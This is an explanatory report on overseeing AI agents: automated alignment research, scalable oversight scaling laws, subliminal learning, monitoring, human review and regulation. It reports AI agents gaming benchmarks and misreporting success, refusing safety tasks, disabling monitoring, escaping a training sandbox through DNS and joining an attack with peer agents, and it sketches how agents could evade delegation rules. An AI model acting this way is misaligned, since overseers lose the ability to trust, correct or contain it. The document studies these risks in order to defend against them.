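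Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents hid a forbidden step from the reviewer or built training data that imitated the benchmark. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

These are only the cases caught by an AI monitor, which was the same model as the agents, so the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent optimizing harder for its score might report only its best runs or tamper with the scoring. They suggest using agents to search for stronger monitoring methods, and training agents so that their reasoning shows more of what they are doing.

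### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of this study a strong model improved much weaker ones, the reverse of bootstrapping. But Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

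The best solution used about 2,400 examples. Developers of open models have published alignment training that used hundreds of thousands of human or automated comparisons, and sometimes more than a million. Those developers had wider aims than reducing ten failures, so the comparison may overstate how efficient Sonnet's method is.

This is the closest experiment so far to one step of bootstrapping, and it went fairly well. But the step was small. The two models score 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment-related training. Sonnet also chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. Above all, Sonnet was reasonably well-behaved, having been through Anthropic's safety training itself, so the experiment can't show what an unsafe model would do when training its successor.

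### How far behind can a judge fall?

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied wider gaps. They treated oversight as a game between a judge and a stronger system that tries to fool it, and measured the gap between them in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. In chess, a player's chance against an opponent is:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

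A player who trails by 400 Elo points wins about 9% of the time. In oversight, a judge may do better or worse than its general ability suggests, because a task can favour one side. For example, finding a contradiction might be easier than hiding one. Engels and colleagues therefore estimated models' skill at overseeing separately from their skill at evading oversight.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models in four games and used the results to estimate how often chains of oversight would succeed when the AI being overseen is 400 Elo points stronger than the initial overseer. The estimated success rate was about 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia (a party game about finding hidden liars), 10% for spotting a backdoor in code, and 9% for a war game. All four rates fell further as the gap grew.

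The same arithmetic shows when several small steps beat one large one. Suppose the judge at each step oversees a slightly stronger system, which becomes the next judge if the step succeeds. Suppose also that the steps are equal and independent, and that all of them must succeed. In the table, a judge with an "edge" of 400 points would beat a system of the same general ability about 91% of the time, instead of half the time with no edge.

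| Number of steps | Gap of 400, no edge | Gap of 400, edge of 400 | Gap of 1,200, edge of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 44% | 19% |
| 12 | Under 0.1% | 25% | 14% |

Dividing the gap into a few steps helps when the judge has a large edge, and a wider gap needs more steps. With no edge, dividing the gap only adds more chances to fail. Too many steps hurt in every column, because even a tiny step can fail. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts for any real system.

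Burns and colleagues used each model to teach a slightly larger one, instead of using the smallest to teach the largest directly. This helped on chess puzzles, helped slightly on language tasks, and made no significant difference to predicting people's preferences.

A judge's method can also give it an advantage. Neil Kale and colleagues, in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), found that weaker models could reliably monitor stronger agents if they read long records in sections and combined their findings. Chen and colleagues used this method to look for cheating. But Kale's monitors became much less reliable when the agent knew it was being monitored, so a test in which the agent doesn't know this may overstate how well a weak judge will do.

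### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, showed that one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data, a danger that even a good judge might miss. The researchers made a teacher model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

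Harmful traits passed on in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from what it wrote, so a person or an AI checking the rest for dangerous content would have found nothing to remove. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

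The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that, if the two start out the same, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. A company therefore runs a greater risk of this effect if it builds a successor from the same starting model as the weaker AI than if it uses a new one.

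In a follow-up, Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced most of the transfer of traits between models to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Leaving those places out of training mostly stopped the trait from spreading, and rewording the prompts usually did too. This makes the effect look easier to prevent, at least for simple traits that researchers planted and knew to look for. Nobody has shown that a complex hidden objective would pass to a successor this way, or that rewording would stop it if it did.

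Chen and colleagues' rules happened to rule this out, because the agents couldn't train a model on text that they or any stronger model had written. About three-quarters of the methods instead used text written by the model being repaired. This is also risky, because rewarding a model for being consistent with itself can strengthen its existing bad tendencies.

### Cheating when honest success is impossible

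In that study, where agents could make honest progress, 2.4% of methods were flagged. Developers also test models on impossible coding tasks, where any apparent success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 results from these tests with far higher rates of 45% for attempted cheating by Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for false claims of success by GPT-5.5.

Trying to fool a test is different from misreporting the result, so these two figures don't show which model is more honest. They also don't give the rate in everyday work, where most tasks have a solution. Redwood Research sees more overselling on tasks whose results a program can't easily check, including much alignment research.

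Training might even encourage this. OpenAI found that several frontier models, partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. Such a model isn't necessarily pursuing the grader's approval for its own sake. If it is, though, it will behave well whenever it expects a grader to notice. Until it works unobserved, the developers may see no difference between it and a model that always behaves well.

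### A misaligned model that passed

According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from Hacker-Opus, a model its developer had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If misaligned models pass an evaluation as often as aligned ones, passing is no evidence that a model is aligned.

One model isn't enough to establish how often this happens. Its developer also made it misaligned on purpose, and accidental misalignment might be easier or harder to notice. But the case shows that a model can pass those evaluations without having good goals.

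Other tests have caught a misaligned model. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a study of models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. Anthropic relies on such audits as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage their successors, though a scheming model would hide its sabotage.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that had not been trained to commit sabotage, placing them in simulated jobs as research assistants at a frontier AI company. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the tests, saw no sabotage of safety research. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused certain safety tasks, citing concerns about the research. Such refusals could also delay a plan that relies on AI to do safety research, though people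 would at least know about them.

Finding no sabotage is more reassuring the more tests are run and the more realistic they are. If testers ran 1,000 scenarios and saw none, they could be about 95% confident that the rate in scenarios like those was below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, 30,000 agents each doing one such task a day would still commit about 90 acts of sabotage daily. The institute made its simulated workplace realistic enough that models couldn't reliably tell it from a real one, but when asked, they could still recognise an alignment test from the task itself.

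### Failures nobody has described

The agents in both of Anthropic's studies always had a score to improve, and even the unseen benchmarks in the August study tested known kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues chose each one to test failures with the same underlying cause as those in the benchmarks the agents worked on. They note, for example, that a model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone told it to, and that a fix for one cause may not work for the other. The agents' success shows that a repair can carry over to new examples of a known failure, but it provides little evidence about failures whose cause nobody has identified.

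The first danger that Chen and colleagues list for automated alignment training is failures that no test measures. Some may be new in more capable models, and others may have seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Without a test, the agents would have no score to improve.

Another danger is that repairs may slow down even when a test exists. An agent that needs half an hour per attempt could make 1,440 attempts in a month of continuous work. If a failure appears only after the model under repair has worked for three days, the agent could make only ten attempts in that month, one after another. Capabilities might then improve faster than safety because capability gains are quicker to measure.

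Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict which new failures the next generation will have. Researchers could also turn a few records of a newly discovered failure into a full test. Both could shorten the time between a failure's first appearance and its repair. But the predictive model can learn only from past failures, and researchers can't build the test until someone notices the failure.

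## How should institutions divide decisions between people and AI?

An institution that runs thousands of AI agents has far more decisions than its staff can consider, so it has to choose which ones they review. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week and its staff can review 200 of them. Suppose also that 1% of the actions account for 80% of the expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Reviewers check their 200 actions before they take effect and catch 60% of the harmful ones.

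If staff pick 200 actions at random, they review 2% of the total and remove 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% of the expected harm. If they review the consequential 1% instead, they remove 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, using only 100 of their 200 reviews.

| How staff use their 200 reviews | Expected harm removed |
|---|---|
| They read 200 actions at random | 1.2% |
| They read the 100 consequential actions, plus 100 others at random | 48.1% |
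| Two people read each of the 100 consequential actions and make independent mistakes | 67.2% |
| They read 200 actions that include only half of the consequential ones | 24% |

Staff would remove almost no harm by spending the spare 100 reviews on ordinary actions, but using them for second opinions would remove another 19% of the harm. The benefit of review also depends on the catch rate. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of an agent's overreaching actions when they decided on every one. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, reading all the consequential actions would remove only 11% of the harm.

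### Finding the consequential actions

The calculation assumes that the company knows in advance which actions are consequential. Deleting a folder may be harmless until someone moves the only copy of the payroll into it. A screening model can take this context into account, but an agent pursuing a harmful goal has an incentive to make its worst action look routine so that nobody reviews it.

The company should therefore spend some of its reviews on actions that the screen let through. Suppose the screen misses half of the consequential actions, leaving 50 among the 9,800 it treats as ordinary. If staff review 100 of these 9,800 at random each week, they will find a consequential one about every two weeks. This would prevent very little harm, but within a few months it would show that the screen was missing many consequential actions.

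OpenAI does something similar with AI reviewers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Simple classifiers check for worrying patterns inside the model, and an AI reviewer examines what they flag, along with a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. For its most advanced training runs, OpenAI skips the classifiers and sends activity straight to the AI reviewer. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human review of flagged actions improves detection but is hard to scale. Most of the sorting therefore has to be automatic.

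### Decisions that people keep

Consequential kinds of decision are easier to recognise than consequential single actions. Pistillo and colleagues focus on decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong, and want companies to disclose which of these they reserve for people. The table takes four decisions from their list and adds hypothetical ways AI agents might get round a rule against delegating them.

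| Decision | Why people should keep it | How agents might get round the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | It may produce a more capable system that nobody has tested | Splitting it into many small runs |
| Deploying a model inside or outside the company | The model gains access to real systems and customers | Calling the deployment a test |
| Weakening the oversight of agents | Later mistakes become harder to notice | Changing a setting that a monitor depends on |
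| Choosing which version of a model to develop further | Its flaws may pass to every later version | Recommending one version and leaving out the others' results |

A rule should limit totals as well as single requests, because agents can split a large job into smaller ones. If agents may start any experiment that uses less than 1,000 processor-hours, they could run forty experiments of 900 hours each and use 36,000 hours without anyone's approval. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much computing power agents can allocate on their own. A company can also prevent agents from starting large runs, for instance by not giving them the necessary passwords, so that the rule doesn't depend on their obedience.

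The list of actions for human review has to stay short. Suppose a cautious manager in the worked example adds 900 ordinary actions to the 100 consequential ones. Staff can then read only a fifth of the list, and if they choose at random, the share of harm they remove falls from 48% to about 10%.

Pistillo and colleagues also mention that companies might reserve for people the decision to shut down agents or training runs. This could delay a shutdown in an emergency, so it would be safer to reserve only the decision to restart them.

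It is unclear which decisions the leading companies will commit to keeping for people. In a November 2026 filing for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but didn't name them. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that its Astra model had to pass before wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

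These rules specify what evidence the company needs, which is different from specifying who makes the decision. Software could compare a test score with a threshold and approve the model. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, "may" review the conclusions, so the published rule doesn't guarantee a review by the group.

Some decisions may be too large for any company to make. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes limiting developers to powerful tools that don't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks humanity as a whole should decide whether to go further. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took a partly similar position at the end of November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they said society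 should decide how far AI should surpass people.

Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on capability, which companies could cross only after proving that they have adequate safeguards. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Society would have trouble deciding when to stop if only the companies could tell how capable their models were.

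### Who can say no?

A second approver can help with the few decisions that people keep. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies write a structured safety document for each frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the document, and any one of them could veto the run.

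Suppose each reviewer stops 60% of bad runs and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Reviewers with a veto | Bad runs stopped | Good runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 19% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% |

A company might accept the extra refusals for a training run that takes months, especially if the researchers can correct the plan and apply again, but it wouldn't accept them for restarting a server. The benefit also shrinks if all three reviewers read the same AI-written summary, because they may then miss the same flaw. One of them could work from the raw results instead, and each could record a decision before hearing the others.

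Reviewers also need some independence from the team whose work they judge. The research vice-president wants the run to go ahead, although OpenAI's guidelines would make safety part of their performance assessment. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject them. A board committee oversees those decisions. The September proposal is stronger because the head of safety could stop a run without persuading anyone else. But the veto offers less protection than it appears to if the chief executive can replace the head of safety for using it.

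### Stopping a run

A veto before training begins doesn't help if something goes wrong during training. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimated that its wider monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

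A month later, the run in which an agent reached an outside chatbot continued for 2.5 hours after a person began reviewing it. The run may have fallen outside the rule, or staff may have first thought the alert was false. Either way, a written deadline doesn't stop a run by itself. OpenAI's September guidelines would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. But a tired engineer can acknowledge an alert without investigating it, so the timer should keep running until someone has cleared the alert.

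The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central stopping system that OpenAI has since built. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer. Once a person or a monitoring model orders a stop, the job ends within 35 seconds. An agent that acts every five seconds could take only seven more actions in that time. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it works again. Control Room already covers frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest.

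An order to stop an agent works only if it reaches the agent. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, which is one reason to let only people decide to weaken oversight. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside Control Room.

Stopping a run also doesn't undo what the model has already produced. If a company has used a misaligned model to write training data or grade another model's answers, the damage may continue in the successor model. Under the September guidelines, developers should therefore track every later use of a model's output, so that they can remove its influence and at least partly reverse a bad decision to use the model.

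### Separate systems for proposing and criticising

People also need real alternatives to choose from. Drexler, who had earlier described AI as a collection of services, proposed an "open agency" model in which some AI systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the approved steps. For example, an engineer who has to move a customer database might ask for twenty plans. Critics look for ways each plan could lose data, and she chooses a plan. Separate agents then carry out the steps, each with its own deadline and budget, while other systems report progress so that she can revise the plan.

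A single agent could hide its real plan. In an open agency, the plan must be readable by other systems, and the person deciding can reject it if it is badly explained. That person can also change the goal in the request, so the planner has less reason to defend it. Drexler thinks this suits large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already involve separate planners, managers and auditors. He sees no need for it in driving or board games, where decisions come quickly and one agent can do the whole job.

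Drexler divides the work into roles, and the same powerful model could in principle fill all of them. This would be convenient but risky, because the critics might share the planner's blind spots or protect its plan. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argued that the design doesn't rule out collusion between the systems. The commenter also saw no reason why a single agent couldn't have a deadline and a budget, in which case these limits wouldn't be an advantage of Drexler's design over a single agent.

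AI agents can cause harm together without planning to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes METR's investigation, in which one agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended task but continued because the task seemed impossible and "peers" were already taking part in the attack. Großmann argues more generally that individually aligned systems can still produce harm as a group.

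An institution can reduce these risks by using models from different developers as critics and preventing them from exchanging messages with the planner. It could also reward critics for finding flaws that tests later confirm. The engineer can still choose only from the plans that the planner proposes, so she could miss a better one. She could ask a colleague to write one plan without AI help and compare it with the planner's.

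### Do people still decide?

A company can follow all these rules on paper while its staff approve whatever the AI recommends. Pistillo and colleagues propose measures that a government could use to detect this. In the most direct one, testers plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a hidden back door in a code change, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

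Institutions should test the whole process. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws. Monitors flag 90 of them, automated filters pass 45 of those on to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 36. The monitors' catch rate is 90% and the reviewers' is 80%, but the whole process catches only 36% of the flaws.

American regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, adds fake weapons to live X-ray images and measures how often its officers spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiners know, alongside samples from real patients, and can face sanctions if they don't.

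No one has published a comparable test of the people who review agents at an AI company. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and his colleagues work, has planted failures in agents' records to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

For non-delegable decisions, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and measuring the share that people override. Testers should also include sound proposals and report override rates for both, because someone who refuses everything would override 100% of the flawed ones. Managers who override 80% of flawed proposals and 75% of sound ones, for example, can hardly tell them apart.

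Large decisions are also rare, which makes a score uncertain. If managers catch four of five planted flaws, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 28% to 99%. If they catch 40 of 50, the range narrows to 66% to 90%. A company that makes ten such decisions a year would have to use exercises as well as live tests. In a live test, someone has to reveal the flaw as soon as the managers decide, before anyone acts on the proposal.

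An X-ray image either contains a gun or doesn't, while experts may disagree about whether a training run is too risky. Testers would mostly plant clear faults, such as a missing test or a false number, so a good score wouldn't show that managers could resist a subtle but mistaken argument. People who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge.

The trial with farm analysts suggests another test for decisions without a right answer. A company could give one group of managers an AI's honest case for one of two reasonable options, and give another group its honest case for the other. If each group mostly chooses the option the AI argued for, the AI's recommendation largely determines the decision.

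Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report the time from an agent's action to the remedy, in three parts:

time to remedy = action to alert + alert to human review + review to remedy

Reporting the parts separately shows which part a company should improve, such as the long last one in the September incident. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the total could also alert a government that reviewers can't keep up.

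Finally, companies would describe any case in which an agent made a decision the company had reserved for people, and would identify lines of research in which AI leads every task. Companies could look better by noticing fewer of these cases, so outsiders need some way to check the reports.

### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

Safety cases give outsiders something specific to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long relied on them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

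If the main claim is that a model can't reach the internet during training, the case might divide it into the claims that the network has no route out, that strong models have tried to escape and failed, and that an alarm sounds if one succeeds. A reviewer can check the evidence for each claim and look for any that are missing. In the September incident, the agent got out through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, so a case that covered only ordinary web traffic would have missed that route.

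OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the company's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment inside and outside the company. They do recommend storing agents' records where nobody can edit them. An outside investigator would need this, because an agent that can rewrite its own record can hide what it did.

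When an AI company writes its own safety case, someone else has to look for what it left out. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Instead, each team gets the access OpenAI thinks its assessment needs.

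Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training didn't encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't provoke subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

The third claim will be particularly hard to establish, since people have read so little of what the agents have done.

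OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers may therefore learn that something is missing but not what it is. Apollo also has a stake in the demand for outside evaluation, which is relevant when reading its proposals for more of it.

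METR's work at Anthropic shows the value of such access, but also that an evaluator who depends on a company's permission can lose the chance to examine the most important question. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that deals with misalignment, and its review records Anthropic's admission that there were "simple ways to disable monitoring". Outsiders would probably not have learned this from a benchmark. But METR's later assessment of Anthropic's pace was heavily redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

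### Who can require an outside check?

Laws can make such checks less dependent on a company's goodwill. Illinois has an audit law, and in September 2026 California's governor approved S.B. 813, on independent organisations that verify AI safety. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the government emergency powers over dangerous AI. Both were still bills in November 2026, when Pistillo and colleagues described them. The researchers found that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require companies to disclose how much of their AI development they have handed to AI agents.

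A compulsory check may also lack the power to stop anything. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If four companies submitted models in one month and CAISI could test only two in time, the other two companies could release theirs without a completed evaluation.

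An evaluator with a veto would need enough staff to use it well, or its delays would push companies and politicians to remove the veto. An evaluator without a veto can still make a difference if it can publish its findings quickly, because customers, insurers and courts can act on them. Either kind is more useful than an evaluator whose findings are confidential and can be ignored by the company.

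### What does the law say about human oversight?

The European Union has the most detailed general requirement for human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. When a system identifies someone from a distance by face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

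These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14. Even when it applies, it won't give anyone a say over most training runs, because developing a successor isn't one of the listed uses.

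A limit on firing people by AI alone, such as California's 2026 limit, protects a worker only if her manager does more than sign off on the AI's decision. A bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2025 would have required a person to review other relevant information, as well as the system's output, when an employer relied mainly on an automated system to dismiss someone. This is closer to a real decision because the manager would have had some basis for disagreeing with the system.

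Governments have addressed this question most clearly for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Their statement created no treaty or inspections, and it covers the decision to launch but not the analysis that leads to it. A president with ten minutes to respond might have little to go on except an AI's warning. The Pentagon had gone further in 2022, when it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision.

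### When oversight protects the institution

Human oversight can make an unsafe system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. The policies can therefore legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who has the final word.

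Suppose a welfare office wants to use a program that wrongly accuses 8% of honest claimants of fraud. The office might have to abandon the program without human review, but with review it can claim that a caseworker makes every decision. If the caseworker overturns only one in eight of the wrong accusations, 7% of honest claimants still face one, and the office keeps using the program because of a review that prevents few errors.

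Before the public reviews and approves the plan, Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. Planted-flaw tests could provide some of this evidence. His argument also applies to AI companies, which could defend an untested release process by saying that "a person approves every release."

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when such a safeguard fails, the human operator can take the blame for an outcome they had little power to prevent. In her account, this protects the automated system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

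In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention when a car drives itself. The driver had failed to do her job, but it was a job people are known to do badly, and Uber had designed it. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

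An engineer who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day is in a similar position. After an accident, the dangerous command will look obvious to anyone reading the record. Großmann notes that negligence law judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. An investigator should therefore see everything that was on the engineer's screen, how long she had to decide, and how many similar requests she had approved that week.

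Companies and lawmakers can avoid this outcome without giving up on human review. An institution that holds a person responsible for a decision should give her the time, information and authority to refuse it, and shouldn't punish her for the delay. The company should remain liable for any harm, even if she approved the action that caused it. Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness, for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and some legal protection for developers of more limited systems. This would give developers a reason to check whether their reviewers catch mistakes.
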